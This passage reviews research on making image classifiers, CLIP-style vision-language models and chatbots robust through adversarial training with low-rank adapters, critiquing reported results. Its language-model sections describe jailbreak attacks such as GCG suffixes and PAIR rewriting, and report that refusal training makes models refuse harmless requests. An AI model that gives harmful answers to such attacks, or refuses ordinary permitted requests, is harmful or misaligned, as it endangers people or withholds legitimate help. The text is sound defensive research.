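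A five-step attack makes each adversarial pre-training update take about six times as much computation, but the backbone needs this training only once and can then be reused for every later adapter. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that a simplified transformer, after adversarial pre-training, can solve new tasks robustly from examples in its input, with no further training. Ordinary pre-training does not achieve this even with unlimited data. However, the proof covers a family of artificial classification problems, and in Hua and colleagues' experiments on photographs, adapters still needed adversarial training to stay robust.

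Availability may determine the choice of starting model. Hua and colleagues could download robust versions of ViT-B and Swin-B, but most public models are standard, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found no robust backbones with 5 to 10 million weights.

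## Does it work for vision-language models?

Low-rank adapters can make vision-language models harder to fool with altered images, but the evidence is more limited than for ordinary classifiers. The papers on AdvCLIP-LoRA and AdvLoRA, two methods designed for this, report clear gains in robustness. However, AdvLoRA's results come mostly from tests with a weak attack, and its scores on clean images are hard to reconcile with its scores under attack. Fine-tuning also puts more at risk in these models, because it could weaken their ability to recognise things they were never fine-tuned to recognise.

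### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, the model in most of these experiments, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Pre-training on captioned images taught the two networks to give an image and its caption embeddings (vectors) that point in similar directions. To classify an image x, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image:

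$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \frac{\phi(x)\cdot t_c}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|t_c\|}$$

Here φ(x) is the embedding of the image and t_c is the embedding of the sentence for class c. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because adding a class takes a new sentence but no training.

The attacker changes the pixels, which moves the image embedding φ(x) but leaves every text embedding t_c fixed. A supervised attack uses the change that most favours the wrong sentences over the right one. An unsupervised attack doesn't use the sentences and moves φ(x) as far as possible from its original position. Unsupervised attacks matter beyond classification because systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, receive their images through a CLIP-like encoder.

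With a supervised attack, CLIP's robust accuracy depends on the wording of the sentences that describe the classes, as well as on the attack and its budget. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial images computed from plain cosine similarity may no longer fool CLIP when similarity is measured with richer class descriptions. Training on such images also gave a less robust encoder.

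### Accuracy on unseen data

For the classifiers in earlier sections, clean accuracy meant accuracy on new images from the dataset used in fine-tuning. That measure is too narrow for CLIP, which people use mainly because it can recognize classes beyond that dataset. A fine-tuned CLIP could do well on the classes in the fine-tuning dataset but forget most of the others.

Researchers test for this by fine-tuning on some classes of a dataset and testing on the rest (base-to-new generalisation), or by fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on others (cross-dataset transfer). They also test on the same classes in unfamiliar forms. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, uses four variants of ImageNet.

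*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) shows how large the loss on unseen data can be. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, for CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at the same perturbation budget. TeCoA trains the image encoder to classify adversarial images correctly. PMG-AFT adds a penalty that keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to undo the unsupervised attack. None of the three methods uses low-rank adapters.

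| Test data | Original CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 / 0.00 | 65.15 / 11.83 | 71.45 / 15.79 | 78.46 / 5.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.16 / 0.00 | 36.30 / 9.39 | 41.51 / 11.12 | 47.38 / 4.59 |
| STL-10 | 96.41 / 0.04 | 81.69 / 31.91 | 84.35 / 35.77 | 89.11 / 17.72 |

TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 21 points on datasets it was not trained on. It raised robustness by about 10 points on the two CIFAR sets and 32 on STL-10. PMG-AFT beat TeCoA on both measures in every row, so staying close to the original model need not reduce robustness. FARE kept the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness.

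These robust accuracies are far below the 40% to 50% that fine-tuned classifiers reached on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, even though the perturbation budget here is half as large and the attack is weaker. Robustness learned on one dataset transfers only partly to others.

*Diversifying Counterattacks* instead proposes a defence that alters each image at test time and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It scored 81.25% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 38.14% under PGD-10, well ahead of all three fine-tuning methods. However, such a defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. If the attack was computed on the unprotected CLIP, the 38.14% is probably too high.

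### Clean accuracy can collapse early

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, traced some of the lost clean accuracy to the first stage of training. They followed a CLIP image encoder while it trained with FARE's loss,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

where θ₀ are the original weights and θ the current ones. Clean accuracy fell sharply and fluctuated early on, most of all at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255.

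FARE's loss guarantees that the clean embedding stays close to its original position only when the loss is low. Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, the loss can never be smaller than the distance the clean embedding has moved. At the start of training, that distance is zero but the loss is large, so the bound still allows a large drift. An update can then lower the loss by making the encoder less sensitive to everything, even if this moves the clean embedding.

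A simple remedy is to add a penalty on the drift, multiplied by a fixed constant. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of constants and found that robustness still came at a steep price in clean accuracy. LORE sets a limit instead:

$$\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

Training enforces this limit with a weight λ(x) that differs from image to image:

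1. For each batch, PGD finds perturbations that push the embeddings away from their original positions.
2. The encoder takes K gradient steps on FARE's loss plus λ(x) times the amount by which the drift exceeds its limit.
3. A small two-layer network, which computes λ(x) from the original embedding, takes one step. It raises λ for images over the limit and lowers it for images within it.

Unlike a fixed penalty, which constrains every image all the time, this method applies a strong penalty only to images that have drifted too far, so the encoder can become more robust on the others. With ρ = 0.1, clean accuracy stayed stable even at 10/255. Raising ρ increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy, and across different values of ρ the method gave a better trade-off than the fixed penalty.

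Khodabandeh and colleagues also prove that the limit keeps the cosine similarity between an image and any sentence within 2√ρ of its original value. This guarantee is weak in practice, because at ρ = 0.1 it allows a change of 0.63. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so if two sentences' similarities to an image differ by just 0.01, one class is 2.7 times as likely as the other. The case for LORE therefore depends on the measured accuracies.

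LORE trains the image encoder's own weights and the small network for λ. It uses no adapter, so it offers none of the savings in gradients and optimiser memory described earlier. But the constraint doesn't depend on which weights are trainable, so one could train an adapter under it. The constraint could well help, because an adapter starts with BA = 0 and hence no drift, but nothing prevents drift during training, as the collapse of a CLIP adapter's clean accuracy in the DAC-LoRA experiments showed.

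### AdvCLIP-LoRA

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA for few-shot training, in which only a handful of labelled images are available for each class. It starts from CLIP-LoRA, an existing method that trains low-rank adapters in CLIP on clean images, and adds an adversary:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(W+BA;\ x+\delta,\ y)\big]$$

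W stands for CLIP's frozen weights, and L compares the image with the sentences for the classes. The algorithm alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Update δ with gradient steps that raise the loss on this batch, starting from the δ left over from the previous batch, and bring it back inside the budget.
3. Update A and B with a gradient step that lowers the loss at the new δ.

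The order of the maximum and the average differs from the objective of Mądry and colleagues, in which every image gets its own worst perturbation. A perturbation that the algorithm carries from batch to batch can't be tailored to each image, and for any model

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The adapter therefore trains against a weaker attack than the one used in a standard PGD test. Reusing δ saves computation because the search doesn't start from scratch, but experiments are needed to measure how much it reduces robustness.

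The method comes with a convergence result. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradients change gradually, and that it is strongly concave in δ, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction and so has a single peak. It makes no such assumption about A and B. Define

$$\Phi(A,B)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(W+BA;\ x+\delta,\ y)\big]$$

Under these assumptions, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of Φ is close to zero. The proof works because there is a single peak, which δ can follow as the adapter slowly changes.

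Real networks don't satisfy the second assumption, because their loss has many separate maxima around an image. Smoothness isn't guaranteed either, because the gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for the full matrix, so it can change arbitrarily fast unless B stays bounded. The theorem makes it less surprising that training settles down, but even where it applies, a point with a small gradient could have poor clean accuracy, poor robust accuracy or both.

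The experiments cover eight datasets and two sizes of image patch (ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32). The adversarially trained adapters were much more robust to FGSM and PGD than CLIP-LoRA's, with slightly lower clean accuracy. A revised version of *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* adds tests on new classes and on other datasets, and claims higher robustness there too than prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

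Neither comparison shows how AdvCLIP-LoRA would do against full fine-tuning. CLIP-LoRA trains only on clean images, so almost any adversarial training should beat it under attack. The comparison with prompt tuning is more useful because it shows that an adapter inside the network can be the better choice when few weights are trainable. FGSM and PGD are also weaker tests than AutoAttack.

### AdvLoRA

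In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval with BLIP, another vision-language model. The model has to find the text in a collection that matches a given image or video, or the image or video that matches a given text. The score is recall, the share of queries for which a correct match appears among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cut-offs and both directions. The attack changes images, or a fifth of the frames in a video, but not text, because people would notice altered words.

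AdvLoRA puts adapters of rank 10 on the attention and feed-forward layers, 2.8 million weights against BLIP's 223 million. It differs from LoRA in how the adapter starts:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors that make up a weight matrix W into ten groups. One adapter matrix receives the ten group centres and the other receives the distance from each vector to each centre.
2. Gradient steps then adjust A and B so that their product comes closer to W.
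3. During adversarial training the layer computes Wx + αBAx, where α is a single trainable number that controls how strongly the adapter acts.

Using distances is odd because a vector that coincides with a centre has distance zero from it, so its own group contributes nothing to the product and the most distant groups contribute most. The second step has to correct this. If it ran to convergence, it would reach the best rank-10 approximation of W from any starting point, and a standard matrix decomposition gives that approximation directly. The clustering can matter only if the second step stops early or if the way the product splits into A and B affects later training.

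On DiDeMo, a video collection, plain LoRA scored 54.22. Clustering raised the score to 55.83, adding the second step to 57.53, and the trainable α to 58.01. The 57.53 is also puzzling, because without α, an adapter that copies W would double the strongest directions of every layer before training began, which should damage the model badly. The code probably multiplies BA by a small constant that the paper doesn't mention.

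The table shows mean recall under attack after adversarial training. UniAdapter, a rival method, inserts small layers and trains 19.5 million weights. The last column gives AdvLoRA's score under the same attack after training on clean data only.

| Data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | UniAdapter | AdvLoRA | AdvLoRA, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO (images) | 73.65 | 57.71 | 66.40 | 76.12 | 60.28 |
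| Flickr30K (images) | 76.02 | 76.82 | 78.42 | 78.75 | 75.51 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 39.90 | 38.83 | 59.50 | 62.28 | 23.12 |
| DiDeMo (video) | 50.25 | 54.22 | 57.92 | 58.06 | 56.15 |

AdvLoRA has the highest score on all four collections and beats full fine-tuning by 2.5 to 22 points. Its lead over UniAdapter is small except on MSCOCO. On DiDeMo, AdvLoRA scored higher after clean training than LoRA did after adversarial training, which suggests that its starting point improves the adapter's learning in general rather than robustness specifically.

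AdvLoRA's 18-point lead over LoRA on MSCOCO deserves some suspicion, because adversarial training didn't help LoRA there. LoRA scored 58.44 under attack with clean training and 57.71 with adversarial training. This is probably not because LoRA has too few trainable weights, since UniAdapter has seven times as many and gained only 0.1 points.

The learning rate may again be the cause. Ji and colleagues list a rate of 0.00001 for images and 0.0001 for video, with no separate rate for LoRA. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If A's entries start at the size that common programs use for a matrix with 768 columns, LoRA's first step changes a typical entry of W + BA by at most about a fifth as much as full fine-tuning does. At the higher video rate, LoRA gained 13.5 points from adversarial training on MSR-VTT but less than two on DiDeMo.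 Ji and colleagues write that LoRA appears to get stuck in a local optimum, but slow learning could produce a similar curve.

Adversarial training took 94% as long with AdvLoRA as with full fine-tuning, and 91% as long with LoRA. Both methods used 85% as much memory as full fine-tuning. The training attack has three steps, so by the count in the section on training costs, LoRA should need 8 units of computation and full fine-tuning 9, a ratio of 89%. The measured time saving is therefore about as large as it could be.

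### A weak attack and a strange clean score

Ji and colleagues train and test with three PGD steps at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for image classifiers. A model fine-tuned with LoRA on clean data still scored 75.28 on Flickr30K under this attack, whereas PGD-10 at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero. Since the weaker attack leaves even an undefended model mostly intact, it can't show much about how good a defence is.

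Ji and colleagues also ran other attacks on AdvLoRA's MSCOCO model. Its score was 76.12 under three PGD steps and 75.39 under twenty, so three steps were nearly enough at this budget. Two attacks that use only the model's outputs did less damage (79.00 for ZOO and 81.62 for Square Attack with 500 queries). They conclude that AdvLoRA beats LoRA under every attack, but the only LoRA score they give for comparison is under PGD-3. None of these tests used a larger budget.

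The clean scores are harder to accept. Full fine-tuning scored 71.65 on unperturbed images, lower than it scored under attack on either MSCOCO (73.65) or Flickr30K (76.02). The paper attributes the clean score to MSCOCO in the text but to Flickr30K in the table's caption. A working attack shouldn't make retrieval easier, so perhaps the clean test used another set-up, or the attack failed on many images. Whatever the cause, the difference between the clean and attacked scores doesn't reliably measure what an attack does to these models.

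On clean images, AdvLoRA scored 79.92, slightly below LoRA (80.02) and about a point below training a single linear layer (80.86). These figures don't support Ji and colleagues' further claim that AdvLoRA beats all the baselines on clean images, though it may well keep clean accuracy about as well as LoRA does.

### Comparisons on equal terms

AdvCLIP-LoRA, AdvLoRA and LORE differ in model, task, training data and budget, so their published scores can't be ranked against one another. Work from 2026 has made comparisons fairer among methods that train the whole image encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reran TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and TGA-ZSR (which also trains the encoder to attend to the right part of the image) on the 1.2 million labelled images of ImageNet. *AGFT* (2026) went further and searched for a new learning rate for PMG-AFT, because the original settings came from a smaller dataset.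 The experiments above have rarely tuned LoRA this way, and neither 2026 paper describes a LoRA baseline.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) comes closest to addressing adapters. It fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet, tests on 14 other datasets with PGD-20, and reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4 points over FARE. Because training the whole encoder takes a lot of compute, it also compares methods at several budgets under visual prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors for the image encoder. Adding LoRA to that comparison, with its own learning rate and an AutoAttack test, would show whether AdvCLIP-LoRA's lead over prompt tuning holds when training on a large dataset. It would also show how far an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning on data not used in training.

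## Does it work for language models?

Language models fine-tuned on perturbed inputs through low-rank adapters get better at labelling noisy text and become less likely to give harmful answers when prompted for them. It is much less clear what the low rank contributes. One study of noisy text trains adapters and full models in the same way but reports only how much each improved. The studies of harmful requests described below compare training methods and don't isolate the adapter's effect.

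Classifiers and chatbots need different measures. A classifier should label text correctly despite typos or missing words, so its robust accuracy is its accuracy on altered text. A chatbot should refuse a harmful request even when someone has reworded or padded it to get around the refusal. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A chatbot's counterpart to clean accuracy is how well it still answers ordinary questions, including how often it refuses harmless ones.

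### What counts as a small change to text?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding. An attacker can only replace, insert or delete tokens, not shift one by 8/255 like a pixel value, so any limit has to apply to the number of changes or their effect on the meaning.

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers by replacing words in their inputs with words that had sufficiently similar vectors. On IMDB film reviews, replacing about 7% of the words cut a small T5 model's accuracy from 80.1% to 4.4%. Llama-7B's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 82.0%, with about 8% of the words replaced. The similarity limit is loose, since words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors.

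Searching through possible texts is slow, so most of the training methods below perturb the embeddings instead. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token vᵢ, the model receives

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \dots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon$$

and PGD can search for the δᵢ as it does for pixels. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations of a deeper layer.

The perturbed vectors usually match no real text. They can move in directions that no choice of words would produce, while a real change of words can move an embedding far beyond ε. Robustness to one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the other. Values of ε also can't be compared directly across models, because their embeddings differ in size.

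### Labels on noisy text

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained classifiers on small datasets and tested them on text with random errors. Their method, SDBN, applies FGSM to the embeddings with ε = 0.0001 and updates the trainable weights using only the perturbed embeddings.

SDBN's baselines were the same fine-tuning without perturbations, NEFTune (which adds random noise to the embeddings) and EDA (which makes random edits to the text). The main test was Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 kinds. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy SDBN added on a small part of Banking77 with the language model DeBERTa-v3. Test texts were either clean or had words replaced, deleted or swapped.

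| Trained part | Clean | Replaced | Deleted | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of trainable weights focuses the adversarial signal, while full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples. But a gain doesn't show each method's starting accuracy. If full fine-tuning was already close to the best possible accuracy, it had little to gain, and LoRA could still be behind it after improving by 20 points.

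LoRA also raised accuracy more on clean text than on noisy text, so the loss of accuracy caused by noise grew by about five points or more. This looks more like better learning from few examples than resistance to noise in particular.

Results with an older and smaller model, BERT-base, suggest that LoRA had more left to learn than the other methods. Each cell shows clean accuracy on Banking77 without and then with SDBN:

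| Share of training data | LoRA | BitFit | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.29 → 43.30 | 44.30 → 48.21 | 58.69 → 63.70 |
| 10% | 66.42 → 72.86 | 67.45 → 70.08 | 78.26 → 80.48 |
| 100% | 91.56 → 91.77 | 90.67 → 90.66 | 92.82 → 93.29 |

With 5% of the data, LoRA with SDBN was still 15 points behind Adapter without it. Cohen and colleagues give one learning rate, 0.0001, for all their experiments, and about 500 examples in batches of 32 allow only a few hundred updates in total. LoRA may therefore have been undertrained, as it may have been in some of the image experiments. The gains almost disappear when training uses all the data.

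The choice of ε probably inflates SDBN's results a little as well. Cohen and colleagues tried 21 combinations of norm and budget on 1,000 Banking77 examples and kept the best. Its score, 72.86%, is also the result they report for 10% of the data, so they appear to have chosen the setting on the test data. Most of the other settings scored between 65% and 71%, compared with 66.42% for plain LoRA. A budget ten times larger gave 63%, and one a hundred times larger gave 4%. But SDBN improved LoRA with little data on all four BERT benchmarks, so selection on Banking77 can't explain the whole effect.

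Typing errors are harder to cover, because one missing letter can make the model split a word into several unfamiliar tokens. On BLESS, a task about the relation between two words, SDBN barely helped when a character was missing (60.67% to 60.84%). A variant, SDBN-h, lists all the single-character edits z of one kind for a text x and trains on the one that maximises

$$\langle g,\ E(z)-E(x)\rangle$$

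where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. This product is a first-order estimate of how much the edit raises the loss. SDBN-h reached 65.14% with a character missing and 62.80% with two swapped, up from 56.82% for plain LoRA. Clean accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point.

Embedding perturbations helped less when the model had to write answers. For those tasks, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write several noisy or reworded versions of each training text and trained on the version with the highest loss. With LoRA on Qwen-2.5-7B and 200 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean text and from 47.4% to 69.0% on text with keyboard errors. Some of this gain may come from the extra text written by a stronger model. Training on a randomly chosen version instead would show how much choosing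 the highest-loss version adds.

These tests used only random noise, not edits chosen to do the most damage. The accuracies are therefore more comparable to accuracy on blurred photographs than to robust accuracy under PGD. The method has modest overhead, though, since it made a LoRA update take 40% longer and barely changed peak memory.

### Training a chatbot to refuse

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented use of adapters for refusals. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a search algorithm appends to a request. R2D2 needed about 166 million forward and backward passes in total, by Xhonneux and colleagues' count. Their method, CAT, perturbs embeddings instead and needed 234,000.

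CAT trains LoRA adapters on all the linear layers of a model whose frozen weights are compressed to 4 bits. Leaving out the cut-offs described below, its loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a fixed refusal, ŷ is a harmful answer, and f_θ gives the probability of an answer. A ten-step attack first finds the δ that makes ŷ most likely. The first term of the loss rewards the refusal, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The last term preserves ordinary behaviour by training on normal conversations, with messages x_u and answers y_u. The second term could fall without limit as ŷ becomes less likely, and in early trials this produced models that refused everything. CAT therefore nearly switches off the first two terms once they pass set values.

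A second method, CAPO, manages without ordinary conversations by comparing the model with its original version θ₀. It minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\,|\,x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the last fraction is 2. The loss is then lowest when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. A higher ratio increases the loss, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

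The table compares five models before and after CAT. MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers out of 10. The harmless requests are 40 commands such as "Tell me a story". The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks, GCG and PAIR, on 40 harmful requests. GCG adds a suffix to the request, while PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting it.

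| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered (%) | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 |
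| Llama2-7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

CAT greatly reduced the success of the suffix attack on every model, but the rewriting attack still worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, where neither attack succeeded on any of the 40 requests and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests. Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

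The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without an attack, GCG's success changed by only one request. Training with one attack step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, although MMLU fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. Single-step training had failed for Mądry and colleagues on images with a large perturbation budget, but it may be enough here because the search for a suffix is much less precise than PGD on pixels.

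### Does robustness carry over from embeddings to text?

The fall in GCG's success shows that some of the robustness to embedding attacks carries over to GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first to estimate the second because it takes less compute. But their p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation of that size would have with only four models.

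The theory is further from practice. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns tasks from examples in its input and has linear attention and a trainable embedding layer. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), that analysis helps explain why embedding perturbations protect against adversarial prompts, and a penalty derived from it improves training. Separate work provides evidence that training on suffixes of one length also protects against quadratically longer ones. Neither result concerns the rank of the update.

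### The cost in usefulness

Benchmarks can miss much of what training does to a chatbot. CAT lowered MMLU scores by less than four points on every model, but the standard MMLU test doesn't use the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With the template, Zephyr-7B trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the R2D2 model refused 308, while the original Zephyr-7B refused none. Scores on MT-Bench, which does use the template, fell by up to 1.8 points out of 10.

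Models can also learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their content, since most harmful requests in the training data are commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely, so they phrased their harmless requests as commands too.

Even this test misses many of the harmless questions that a model stops answering after adversarial training. *MixAT* (2025) adds harmless questions that look harmful. The Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT answered 97.5% of the 40 plain requests but only 50.8% of the harmful-looking questions, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

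### Latent adversarial training and MixAT

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed in 2024, moves the attack inside the network. If H is the table of activations at some layer, the training loss is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde H-H\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y\big)$$

where f_θ(x; H̃) is the output when H̃ replaces H. The attack only has to run the layers above that point, which saves some computation. An adapter or the full set of weights can be trained this way. For chatbots, the adversarial term again pushes towards a refusal and away from a harmful answer.

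MixAT addresses a weakness of both CAT and LAT, which perturb only the area around the original request. A thorough rewording lies far outside that area. MixAT therefore begins with a reworded request and perturbs its embeddings:

$$\hat x=x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in\mathcal R(x),\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Here 𝓡(x) is a set of paraphrases designed to persuade the model. A parameter sets how often a batch starts from a paraphrase rather than the plain request.

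The results below are for Zephyr-7B. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if the model gives a harmful answer when asked directly or under any of six attacks. AutoAttack scores image models similarly. KL and SFT are two versions of LAT's loss.

| Training | MMLU | Lookalikes answered (%) | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
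| R2D2 | 56.1 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 50.8 | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| LAT, KL | 55.4 | 93.2 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| LAT, SFT | 22.9 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 56.4 | 94.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 55.8 | 74.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

MixAT is far ahead in the last column, and it answers more lookalikes than CAT. A model trained on paraphrases and perturbations in separate examples scored 22.5% in the last column, only three requests more than MixAT, but it answered just 47.2% of the lookalikes. Combining the two in the same example therefore mainly reduced needless refusals.

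Clean performance fell more on Llama3-8B, where MixAT lowered the share of lookalikes answered from 98.0% to 40.0% and the MT-Bench score from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. LAT's results varied between training runs. On the same model, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests with the released LAT weights and on 67.5% with weights from a rerun.

Success rates for the same attack are not reliably comparable across papers. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR's success as 10% on Zephyr-7B with CAT and 60% on the R2D2 model. In the MixAT experiments, the rates were 42.5% and 7.5% on what appear to be the same released models, which reverses their order. PAIR's strength depends on which model does the rewriting and how many attempts it gets, so it may differ between papers.

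### What does the adapter itself do?

*MixAT* also examines how low-rank adapters, compressed weights, chat templates and random sampling affect training and testing, and reports blind spots in current methods. But it compares CAT, LAT and MixAT as training methods, so those scores don't measure the effect of low rank. Xhonneux and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any model, because of the cost.

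The nearest comparison comes from text classification. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained three language models to classify film reviews and attacked them by appending ten tokens found with GCG. They ran LAT on all the weights, CAT through LoRA at rank 16, and LAT through a small module called ReFT at rank 64. ReFT changes the activation h at one layer to

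$$h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

where R and W are thin matrices and b is a short vector. Apart from the constant Rᵀb, this is an ordinary low-rank correction BAh with B = Rᵀ and A = W − R. The table gives GCG's success rate on 100 reviews:

| Model | No defence | LAT, all weights | CAT, LoRA | LAT, ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
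| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 19% | 33% |

Training all the weights produced the most robust version of each model. But the LoRA runs perturbed embeddings while the full runs perturbed a deeper layer, and the budgets and numbers of attack steps also differed. To save computation, the ReFT runs generated their attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. When the attacks were generated on the complete model instead, the attack success rate for ReFT on Pythia-1.4B fell from 33% to 26%, still above the 14% for full LAT.

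The order also changed with the task. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded on 29% of emails in a spam-detection task after full LAT and on 8% after ReFT. On an artificial password task, the rates were 88% and 52%. These results do not consistently show that a low rank makes a language model less robust. GCG ran for only ten rounds, so a longer search might succeed more often against all the defences.

How well the correction worked depended heavily on which tokens and layers it was applied to. ReFT is often applied only to the last token, but attention can carry an attack on earlier tokens past that point. When He and colleagues corrected twenty tokens instead of one, GCG's success on Pythia-1.4B fell from 61% to 26%. LoRA avoids this problem because it changes the weights that process every token. Corrections near the end of the network also worked badly.

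The savings are clearer than the effect on robustness. ReFT with the pruned attack model used 57% to 74% less peak memory than full LAT, whereas LoRA saved Wang and colleagues only 6% on a vision transformer with far fewer weights. Time per step fell by only 13% to 32%, because the attack still takes most of the computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAT with LoRA needed slightly more computation per step than full LAT, probably because its attack took ten steps instead of eight.

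Cohen and colleagues come closest to isolating the adapter's effect on robustness to noisy text, because they apply the same perturbation to LoRA and to full fine-tuning. They could settle much of the question of whether the adapter itself helps by publishing the accuracies behind the gains, with a learning rate tuned for each method. They also cite a 2025 thesis by More, which found LoRA more robust to noise and attacks than full fine-tuning.

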